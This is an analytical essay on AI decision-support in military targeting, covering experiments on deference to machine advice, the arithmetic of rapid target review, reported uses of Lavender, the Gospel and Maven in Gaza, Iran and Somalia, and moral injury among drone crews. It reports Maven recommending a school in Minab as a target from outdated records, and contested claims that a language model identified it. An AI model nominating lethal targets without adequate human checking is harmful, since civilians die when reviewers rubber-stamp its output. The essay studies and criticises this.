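In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets operate a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers. The stranger might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of a commercial object detector, and others had none.

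The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. The researchers suggest that people trust their own eyes over a machine's description of what is in front of them. They also mention a simpler explanation, that they had warned the cadets the labels might be wrong.

The cadets relied on their own eyes and did not always judge well. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used the standard kind of model for such choices, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets were right about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, meaning that they usually shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels could have improved accuracy a lot here but apparently didn't, although with so few cadets the study could easily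 have missed an effect of several percentage points. In the other set, cadets were right about 95 percent of the time, so labels could hardly have improved their accuracy.

This result should worry people who hope AI will protect civilians. Much of the argument for such tools is that they will correctly label a camera that a frightened soldier mistakes for a gun, but the label doesn't help if the soldier ignores it.

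### Why the results disagree

The table compares what people had to go on in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 US adults | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Partly hidden aircraft, 7 or 10 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
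| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets; 702 matched adults | Same task, easier rounds | Followed 8% and 18% of wrong AI advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Approved strikes more readily on human intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Video of the person, about 20 seconds | No detectable effect of labels |

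Much of the pattern fits the idea that people lean on advice when they can't see the answer themselves. People deferred most when the evidence had disappeared, and showed no detectable deference when it was still on the screen. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people also switched answers more when more of the aircraft was hidden. If this idea is right, a reviewer will probably find it easier to reject a wrong box around a truck than a wrong claim that two weeks of phone records show someone is a courier.

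But people act on how well they *think* they can see. Holbrook's participants kept their first answers when they felt confident, and those answers were more often right. The Australian cadets seem to have felt confident about the camera too. Confidence protects people from bad advice only to the extent that it tracks their accuracy, and otherwise it leads them to ignore good advice.

Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing on a machine's advice. The Israeli personnel were more cautious when many civilians were at risk, and Holbrook's participants were reluctant to relabel civilians as enemies. A system that nominates targets mostly advises reviewers to treat someone as an enemy, which is the advice people resist, so tests with neutral identifications may exaggerate how much reviewers would defer to it. Fear of an imminent attack could easily reverse this caution, as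 it seems to have done in Kabul, where no machine gave advice.

Warnings that a machine can be wrong only partly explain whether people follow its advice. The Australian researchers told cadets that the labels could be wrong, and the cadets apparently ignored them. Holbrook's robot told people that it could be wrong, but they followed it anyway. Perhaps a warning works only if people have something else to rely on.

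The participants differed too. On the same aircraft task, cadets resisted wrong advice much better than civilians of the same age. But military training doesn't make people immune to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on command-and-control exercises. They then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human.

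The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so this wasn't automation bias. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. Still, after three months of working together, the robot had no more or less influence than a human.

### Software that is rarely wrong, and what it leaves out

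Tossell's experiment was unusually long, though it measured the effect of advice on a single dilemma. Most of the others took minutes. Holbrook's participants made 12 judgments, the West Point cadets made ten in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and the Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video. The main exception is the Central Florida drone experiment, in which students agreed with the software less over the course of two hours.

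Short experiments can test whether people give in to a machine that contradicts them. They are much worse at testing complacency, which develops as people learn that they can safely stop checking. In these tasks the participants had no other work competing for their attention, and they had little checking to skip because the evidence was usually either in front of them or gone for good.

The advice was also wrong too often to show how people treat a reliable system. If a real system made one mistake in 100 nominations, 89 percent of participants in a 12-trial experiment would see no mistakes, and a researcher would need about 1,000 trials per person to observe ten. To keep experiments practical, researchers make the machine wrong about half the time, but this removes the long run of correct answers that Lyell and Coiera's review associates with the most user errors. The low rates among the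 West Point cadets are therefore weak evidence of what the same people would do after a month with software that had never given them a wrong answer.

Errors of omission have received even less attention. Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't detect them, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Australian clips without labels don't fill the gap, because with no labels at all, a cadet had no reason to think that software had already checked the scene. The harder case for a reviewer is a busy courtyard in which the software has put boxes around six people and missed a seventh. A fairly simple experiment could test whether reviewers would find that seventh person less often than they would in footage without boxes.

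## Approving many targets quickly

A reviewer who trusts the software exactly as much as it deserves and never loses focus can still approve many mistaken targets if nominations come too fast. Training reviewers out of their biases would not solve this problem, because it comes from the number of nominations and the time available for each.

### The arithmetic of review

The expected number of mistakes that get through is

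wrong approvals = nominations × share that are wrong × chance that the reviewer misses an error

Suppose software nominates 200 targets a day and 10 percent of them, or 20, are wrong. The table shows the results for three reviewers, assuming none of them rejects a correct nomination.

| Errors caught | Wrong approvals per day | Wrong approvals in 30 days | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 120 | 92% |
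| 50% | 10 | 300 | 95% |
| 10% | 18 | 540 | 99% |

The worst reviewer has the highest approval rate, but a high rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is bad. If the software improved until only two of the 200 nominations were wrong, a reviewer who caught both would also approve 99 percent. The same approval rate can therefore mean no mistaken approvals or 18 a day, and somebody has to recheck approved targets to find out which. A second team that examined 30 of the 198 approvals from scratch would find two or three mistakes on average if 18 were mistaken and none if all were correct, provided the team could recognise a mistake.

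One person can review 200 nominations in 67 minutes at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the review takes 33 hours, or one eight-hour shift without breaks for just over four people. At two hours each, it takes 400 hours, or the same shift for 50 people.

More nominations also leave less time for each one, which probably makes reviewers miss more. Two people who share 200 nominations over an eight-hour shift have nearly five minutes for each. If the software produces 400 for the same two reviewers, they have less than two and a half. If their catch rate then falls from 80 to 50 percent, wrong approvals rise fivefold, from 4 a day to 20. Those catch rates are invented, since there are no public figures on how accuracy changes with review time for real nominations.

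More accurate software doesn't necessarily compensate for a higher volume of nominations. If the software's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent but its nominations rise from 200 to 800 a day, a reviewer who still catches 80 percent of errors will let 8 through each day instead of 4.

Extra reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If two people each catch 80 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss 4 percent, or about four errors every five days in the original example. But if both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

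### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern two Israeli systems. The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender proposes people. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites reporting that the Gospel recommended sites, including the homes of junior operatives, faster than any human analysts could. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target, getting through dozens a day and contributing nothing except "a stamp of approval".

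That account comes from an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and published their claims in April 2024. The officers said the 20 seconds went mainly on making sure that the target was a man. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the job into legal qualification (what kind of person forces may attack), classification (whether this person is one), and identification and location (whether he is really the person at that address). Checking for a man's voice does very little for any of these, since a civilian man who shares a fighter's name would pass.

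The Israeli military denied the claims. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But if the database scored people on their links to Hamas, officers could still have used it to nominate targets. The more important disagreement is about how carefully officers checked the results, and neither side has published records that would settle it.

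Judging by the officer's own numbers, workload probably wasn't the whole problem. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, while someone with an eight-hour shift and no other duties could have spent eight minutes on each. The officer may well have had other duties, but a queue of dozens doesn't by itself require 20-second decisions, and somebody had apparently decided that 20 seconds was enough.

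Commanders reportedly accepted both misidentified targets and civilian deaths. According to the six officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then let officers rely on its lists. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people listed, 3,700 of them were listed wrongly, though there is no public figure for how many the military attacked. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. A more attentive reviewer might have caught more of the wrong names, but could not have changed how many civilians the rules allowed officers to risk killing in a strike on a correctly identified junior fighter.

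### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement carried by Newswav that people would always make the final decisions, but that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

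A fast campaign can include slow reviews. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, but the military could have started before the first day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. It also reports that some of the intelligence was years old. Anyone rechecking the old entries would have had to do it while the list was growing.

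On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

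An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit. KEYT reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. By late November the Pentagon had not published them, although other officials had confirmed US involvement to reporters.

The most detailed account of AI's part comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended the site for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars took minutes in this one. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

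The military had other chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", the military ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

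If these accounts are right, the records were wrong before Maven recommended the site, and a slower process that used the same records might also have led to a strike on the school. Reading the record for longer would not have helped much. Reviewers needed a recent photograph, an old one, and enough time to compare them. Maven's speed may have mattered because it removed hours in which somebody might have made that comparison, but no published evidence shows that anybody would have.

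Küsters and Conradie go further and call it increasingly certain that Claude, the language model then integrated into Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that blaming AI misses the more worrying truth. These sources are weak support for such a specific claim. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. He may be right, but a person can make that decision by approving an outdated record.

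Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a similar argument to O'Connor, calling the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". These are expert opinions. Measurements would be more useful, and Central Command could provide some by publishing how long reviewers spent on each Iranian target and how often they rejected one. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, suggest questions for defence officials about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm.

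### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, in an analysis published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, tried to measure what happened to civilians after Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the counts.

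| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths goes with the rise in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

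Strikes would be expected to increase if Maven found more targets, but the rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who had headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" changed dramatically. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

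Looser rules alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The rules changed in March and Maven arrived in December, so the "before" period includes at least eight months under the new rules. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the software from those of the policy.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, so researchers may attribute another country's strike to the United States. A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used it.

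The US military may not always know which of its strikes AI assisted. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find them. The military later admitted killing one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI played a part in that strike, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it hit one of those targets. If the military can't tell which strikes AI assisted, it can't calculate an error rate for them.

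Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy was below 30 percent. The models have probably changed a good deal since then. Even if they haven't, these figures don't show how often target nominations are wrong, because they measure object identification. A missed truck, for example, lowers a detector's accuracy without producing a wrong nomination.

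Maven's part in a single attack is clearer in the 2019 strike near Barisha, where it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. According to Shabibi, most US surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. Without the detection, the ground commander might never have had to decide about the vehicle, and the men in it might have driven home. But the commander still chose to attack, and one case can't show whether Maven more often exposes civilians to attack or helps forces avoid harming them.

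Shabibi found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm. Palantir told the investigation that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they can't refute it either, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven.

### When every target is lawful

The formula for wrong approvals gives zero if the software never makes a mistake, but Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that faster targeting could still make wars much more destructive. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, lets armed forces attack enemy fighters and military objects but doesn't require them to attack every one. Armies often attack fewer targets than the law allows, for moral or practical reasons or because they can't find or strike them all.

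Software weakens the last of these limits. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law allows attacks that kill bystanders if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, and it applies this test to each attack. Thousands of attacks could each pass the test and together destroy much of a city.

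So a reviewer who correctly approves every lawful target wouldn't prevent the harm that worries the two scholars. Someone would also have to ask whether the attack is worth making. One of their proposals is to tighten the rule on civilian harm, for example by presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if that harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

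The argument is theoretical, as he also says, and it depends mainly on what armies would do without the software. Two sides that hate each other enough may destroy everything they can reach anyway, and air forces devastated whole cities in the Second World War without AI. An army's attacks are also limited by the aircraft and bombs it has, not only by how many targets it can find.

Evidence from Iran may show that finding targets can be the main constraint. According to O'Connor, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. This is consistent with the idea that forces will strike most of what they have listed, and less so with the idea that software keeps the list growing indefinitely.

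### What to do with the time saved

Defenders of these systems reply that faster processing can give people more time to think. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. Talbert criticises how speed affects command, but cites US Air Force tests of tools that shortened the process while directing people's attention to the right cues. He also accepts that missile defence may have to operate faster than people can make judgments.

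The reply is right about what the software makes possible. If a team has 80 working hours a day and spends two hours on each nomination (110 minutes gathering data and ten judging it), it handles 40 nominations a day. If 10 percent are wrong and the team catches half of those, it approves two mistaken targets a day.

Now software cuts the gathering to ten minutes. The team can keep to 40 nominations and spend 110 minutes judging each. If this raises its catch rate to 80 percent, it approves fewer than one mistaken target a day. Or it can keep its ten-minute judgments and handle 240 nominations, in which case it approves 12 mistaken targets a day. The commander decides how to use the hours the software saves.

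The evidence so far mostly suggests that commanders are choosing volume. Army leaders wanted 1,000 decisions an hour. Airwars reports that the former director of the agency that runs much of Maven said last year that the system had reached that rate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answers were right.

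The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compared every listed site with recent satellite images and public maps could plausibly have flagged the school. But someone would still have needed time to look into the warning, and apparently no one spent that time on the alerts that existed before the strike.

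## Moral injury among people who watch and strike from a distance

A person who approves a target from an outdated record may learn the next day that it was a school. Researchers use the term moral injury for lasting distress after doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or being ordered into acts that violate one's moral beliefs. The US Air Force has surveyed its drone crews about their mental health since 2010, but has asked mostly about post-traumatic stress and exhaustion.

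### Two accounts of the injury

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s, after treating American veterans of the Vietnam War. On Shay's account, moral injury happens when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. He compared his patients with Achilles, whose commander Agamemnon wrongs him in the *Iliad*. Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, stress that by "what is right" Shay meant a code the whole army shared. The injury damaged a soldier's trust in his leaders more than his private beliefs.

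In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues proposed the definition of moral injury that most researchers now use. It covers committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. A sensor operator who guides a missile onto a car with a child inside could suffer moral injury, and so could an analyst who saw the child but couldn't get a warning through.

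Suppose a commander falsely tells a crew that someone has checked a house for civilians, and the crew's missile kills a family. Litz's definition focuses on the killing and Shay's on the lie. Even if the house had been empty, the crew could still have felt betrayed.

Some orders could injure people in both ways. Experts told The New York Times that the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean put analysts, sensor operators and drone pilots at risk of moral injury, because they may find the killings legally dubious or morally appalling (*Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say*, 2025). The experts were making a prediction and had no measurements of those troops.

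Shay distinguished moral injury from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which he saw as habits that keep people alive while others are trying to kill them and that persist after the danger has passed. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) cites clinicians who associate PTSD with fear, flashbacks and being easily startled, and moral injury with sorrow, shame and alienation. Either can involve guilt and a loss of trust, so one person can easily have both.

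Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of being ineffective at work. An overloaded accountant can have it even if the work harms no one.

Guilt may also be fitting. A pilot who skips a check and kills a bystander ought to feel guilty, and the feeling may lead him to make amends or change how he works. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI teams, treats moral injury as an overdeveloped sense of responsibility. That describes an analyst who blames herself for a strike she argued against. But fitting guilt can also be disabling, and a pilot who was reckless and still can't function years later is morally injured too.

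### Measuring the injury instead of the event

Litz's definition, read literally, is a list of events, and many questionnaires also measure events. On the Moral Injury Events Scale, people rate how far they agree with nine statements, such as "I am troubled by having witnessed others' immoral acts". Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, say that such scales mainly record exposure, and that most people exposed to these events do not develop serious problems.

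A survey of 1,232 American combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders used a newer questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. Respondents describe an event and rate how much each of 18 reactions to it has bothered them in the past month, from 0 to 4. A total of 27 or more out of 72 indicates probable moral injury. In the survey, 47.3 percent reported a potentially injurious event but only 6.0 percent scored 27 or more, so counting exposure as injury would have overestimated the rate of probable moral injury about eightfold.

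Griffin and colleagues discarded 279 event descriptions that were too vague or off topic, including one about personal goals the respondent had not achieved. A questionnaire with only tick-boxes would have counted some of these respondents as exposed. The team then analysed 645 people who had described a relevant event. About 75 percent had minimal symptoms, 20 percent moderate and 5 percent severe. Three of the 33 people with severe symptoms scored in the normal range for both PTSD and depression, so a clinic that screened only for those conditions would have missed them.

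Acampora and colleagues question a more basic idea, accepted by most researchers, that an event causes symptoms by damaging a person's moral beliefs. They argue that this view requires many untested assumptions about where moral beliefs come from and why violating them harms some people but not others. They suggest treating moral injury as a breakdown in relationships, partly because the leading therapies already try to repair relationships. Litz himself has worried that the scales may be unreliable, since they depend on patients' own assessments of what happened and how it affected them.

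The argument from therapy is fairly weak, because a treatment can help without addressing the cause. Acampora's team, who are philosophers, say clinicians would have to develop and test the alternative. But if the team is right, the same strike might morally injure one crew and not another, depending on how their commanders treated them afterwards.

### What surveys of crews and analysts found

*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey of Air Force drone crews. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports a later survey by Chappelle's group of people who had witnessed at least one traumatic event during drone missions. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the medical and personnel records of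 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014. *Sources of Stress and Psychological Health Outcomes* (2019) covers Air Force intelligence staff who monitor battlefields around the clock and support strikes.

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force drone crew members | 4.3% met the symptom criteria for PTSD |
| *Combat and operational risk factors* | 715 Air Force drone personnel exposed to a traumatic event | 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD |
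| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army drone operators | 3.26% had a PTSD diagnosis, against 6.87% of other soldiers |
| *Sources of Stress* | 1,717 active-duty Air Force intelligence staff | 19% were psychologically distressed and 29% had high emotional exhaustion |

None of these figures is a rate of moral injury. The PTSD rates are below the 10 to 18 percent that Chappelle and colleagues cite for troops returning from deployment, but the rates of distress and exhaustion among intelligence staff are higher than estimates for other military groups.

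The true PTSD rates may be higher. Chappelle and colleagues mention a review of medical records in which fewer than 1 percent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis, so records probably miss many people who report symptoms in an anonymous survey. One likely reason, which a former analyst describes in RAND's *Intelligence Work Is Exciting. And Traumatizing* (2022), is that intelligence staff may fear losing their security clearance if they ask for help, and the law often forbids them to discuss their work with their families. Only 49 percent of the crews answered the anonymous survey, and those who didn't may have been in better or worse health.

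After adjusting for differences such as age and time since the last combat deployment, Nelson and colleagues still found that drone operators had a 34 percent lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis than other soldiers. But operators were also 35 percent less likely to take a screening questionnaire, and those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers. The researchers suggest that operators may play down their symptoms to avoid being taken off duty, or that the Army may select resilient people for the job. They followed soldiers for only two and a half years on average, so they would have missed problems that appeared later.

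*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, concludes that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. It gives the rate in Nelson's study as 8.2 percent, but the original figure is 3.26 percent. It also cites that study as evidence that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt than crews who only watch, although Nelson's team neither measured guilt nor compared the two groups. The review's account of how prolonged surveillance alters operators' brains is a hypothesis. Its better point is that standard measures of PTSD, which focus on fear, may miss people whose main trouble is guilt.

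### Civilian deaths and long hours

In *Combat and operational risk factors*, people had more PTSD symptoms if they had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths. This was true whether or not they had anticipated the risk to bystanders, so anticipating civilian casualties doesn't seem to protect the people who plan a strike from being harmed by them.

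Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring moral injury itself in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. They surveyed roughly 370 drone personnel about 16 kinds of combat event seen remotely, support at work, and moral injury. Events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible were most strongly linked to moral injury scores. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support. Support from leaders was associated mainly with feeling less betrayed, as Shay's account would predict.

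However, the team measured moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, which includes items about witnessing immoral acts. People who have watched more civilians die are more likely to agree with those items, so part of the link comes from recording the same events twice. Someone who feels betrayed by their leaders will also probably rate them as unsupportive, whichever came first. The researchers also warn that the people with the worst experiences may already have left the job.

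Ordinary working conditions seem to matter too. In the 2014 survey, people who worked 51 hours a week or more were about 2.4 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria as those who worked 30 to 50. Those who had spent more than two years in the job were about 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. Both estimates are very uncertain because only 47 people met the criteria. Neither was statistically significant once the researchers also accounted for shifts, age, rank and other factors. Shift patterns had no reliable effect of their own. Intelligence staff named understaffing, long hours and excessive workload among their main sources of stress.

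Long hours could raise PTSD scores without any trauma, because some of the symptoms are also signs of tiredness. About a third of the crew members who did not meet the criteria for PTSD reported at least moderate trouble sleeping, and one in eight had trouble concentrating. People on rotating night shifts may also feel cut off from others and lose interest in hobbies, both of which the questionnaire counts as symptoms. But tiredness alone isn't enough to meet the criteria, because people also had to report intrusions, such as disturbing memories of a military experience.

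An air force that shortened its shifts might therefore improve these scores substantially without changing how anyone feels about a strike. The improvement would be a good reason to shorten shifts, but it would not show whether moral injury had fallen.

### Whether distance numbs and watching wounds

Nelson and colleagues consider a theory that the UN investigator Philip Alston raised in 2010, that killing through a screen comes to feel like a video game. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, argues the opposite, that crews are physically far from their targets but see them so closely that they come to regard them as human beings again. A Reaper crew may watch a man play with his children for a week before killing him, while a bomber pilot may never see the people below.

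Distance may also remove a source of justification. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms, discusses the "moral permission" that soldiers usually feel when they are in danger. A remote pilot in Nevada is in no danger, so she cannot tell herself, as a soldier under fire can, that she had to kill to survive.

Many drone pilots react emotionally to killing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a study by Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer, in which about 74 percent of the drone pilots interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first strike. The proportion was about the same whatever they had done before. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes someone who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper: "The body's reactions are the same." The person described a dry mouth and a sick feeling before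 firing.

These reactions are evidence against the idea that a screen makes killing feel unreal from the start. But a study of first strikes can't rule out that repetition numbs people later.

It is also an overstatement to say that intimate watching wounds most of the people who do it. In the surveys, roughly 95 percent of Air Force drone personnel did not meet the criteria for PTSD. The diagnosis rate was also low among Army operators, who may personally know the soldiers they see killed because many belong to the same units. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that 78 percent of 41 Israeli operators had viewed battlefield scenes, yet the group's average depression and anxiety scores were below the diagnostic thresholds. A few operators could still have been doing badly without raising the averages above those thresholds, and a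 sample of 41 would include only a few such people.

Many people probably react strongly to a strike and then recover, while a minority do not recover. The surveys can't show whether intimacy makes the difference, because none seems to have recorded how long crews watched the people they killed. Time in the post is a poor substitute, since a crew member with three years of experience has watched more people than a newer one but has also lost more sleep. Researchers could compare crews who had followed a target for days with crews who took over minutes before the strike.

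Going home every day may cause its own problems. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, an article in a journal for military chaplains, describes a crew member who tracks a man on a screen in the morning and is stuck in traffic by five. Deployed soldiers at least live among people who know what happened. But drone crews can see family and friends every evening, which may help some of them even if they can't talk about work.

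### What machine nominations might change

When software nominates the target, the reviewer might feel less guilty because the choice was shared. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* provides some experimental support for this idea. Participants decided how much money to give a stranger and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference wasn't simply due to selfish people choosing to use it. The researchers infer that the AI made keeping the money feel less wrong.

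In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2024) designed a military task to test how autonomous systems affect moral decisions and people's sense of control. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* describes a related experiment in which cadets played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets said they felt less responsible when an AI advised them. Researchers call such an effect moral buffering. Because the strikes were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how someone would feel a year after a real one.

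There is also some evidence against the idea. Drone crews already share their decisions with commanders, lawyers and analysts, and crew members who felt *shared* responsibility for harm to bystanders had more symptoms. They might have felt even worse acting alone, but sharing the decision didn't remove the burden.

Reviewers might instead feel more guilty because they approved something they could not check. Alexander makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. A company commander can't control what each Marine does in action, but still feels responsible if one of them commits a crime. Alexander thinks people who work closely with machines may come to feel the same responsibility for what the machines do. A reviewer seems to have even more reason to feel responsible, because the strike needed their approval. Alexander calls his argument a theoretical exploration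 and says research on the subject is sparse.

Powerlessness does appear harmful in more familiar kinds of military work. Easterbrook, Plouffe and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, analysed a survey of 2,941 serving members and veterans. Among those who had deployed, the stressful experiences that best predicted moral injury scores were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat because of the rules of engagement. This team too used the Moral Injury Events Scale, so their results have the same problem of counting events as injuries. A reviewer with 20 seconds and a long queue is powerless in a different way, and may resemble these soldiers only loosely.

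A third possibility is betrayal. On Shay's account, only someone with authority can betray, which rules out the software but not the people who told reviewers to trust it. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand may have had reason to feel betrayed, since the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that operators who doubt the fairness of a system's criteria may come to distrust the whole organisation that asked them to use it. Colon Rivera's results on leaders fit this idea, but nobody in that study was asked about software errors.

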